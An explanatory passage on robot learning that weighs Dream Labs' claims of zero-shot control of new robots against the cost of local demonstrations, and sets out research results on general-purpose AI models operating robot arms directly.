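These methods all supply more training data, but a model that could control a new robot straight away would make the local demonstrations unnecessary. The start-up Dream Labs says Dream-1, which it released in October 2026, can do this. According to the company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a user connects a robot to its online service, and the model can start performing tasks without demonstrations from that robot or further training. The company says this also works for tasks and places the model has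 never encountered.

Dream-1 is a world action model, which predicts future video as well as the robot's actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that its forerunner, DreamZero, could adapt to a new robot with 30 minutes of unscripted "play" data from that robot. DreamZero also learned from video without recorded actions, and 10 to 20 minutes of such video from people or other robots improved its performance on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms.

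The evidence for Dream-1 comes from the company itself. Its examples include folding a shirt, hanging a mug on a hook and putting an egg in a carton, on robots at partner sites in several countries and on an 18-year-old research robot. The company limits its claim to "many" robots with two arms and simple two-fingered grippers, and reports "early signs" that the model generalises to new robots. It shows up to five selected runs for each simulated robot. These examples show that the model can sometimes do the tasks, but not how often it fails. Even if the model needs no demonstrations from a new robot, it may have learned from demonstrations on other robots.

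If the claim holds up, D falls to zero for these robots, but an hourly fee replaces it. Dream Labs charges from $3 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 homes that each use their robot for an hour a day would pay a total of about $11 million a year, compared with a one-time cost of $60 million for the local demonstrations. A factory robot that runs 16 hours a day would cost $17,500 a year, nearly five times the $3,600 for its own demonstrations.

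General-purpose AI models may remove the need for robot trajectories more completely. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Yoon, Müller and Koltun, 2026), such a model commanded the arm directly and adjusted its actions during the task, with no demonstrations or task-specific training. It succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts across twelve tasks and three physical robots. On RoboLab-120, a benchmark of robot tasks, it scored 85.6%, against 49.2% for a leading vision-language-action model and 42.9% for a leading world action model.

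Unlike the agent that solved tasks using the simulator's own data, this one also worked on physical robots. It could learn from its own attempts, too. When Yoon and colleagues let it keep a memory between episodes, its failure rate on a set of two-armed tasks fell by more than three quarters, without any expert recordings. But a general-purpose model has to run throughout every task, so the user pays for computing with each request, even when a factory repeats the same request many times.
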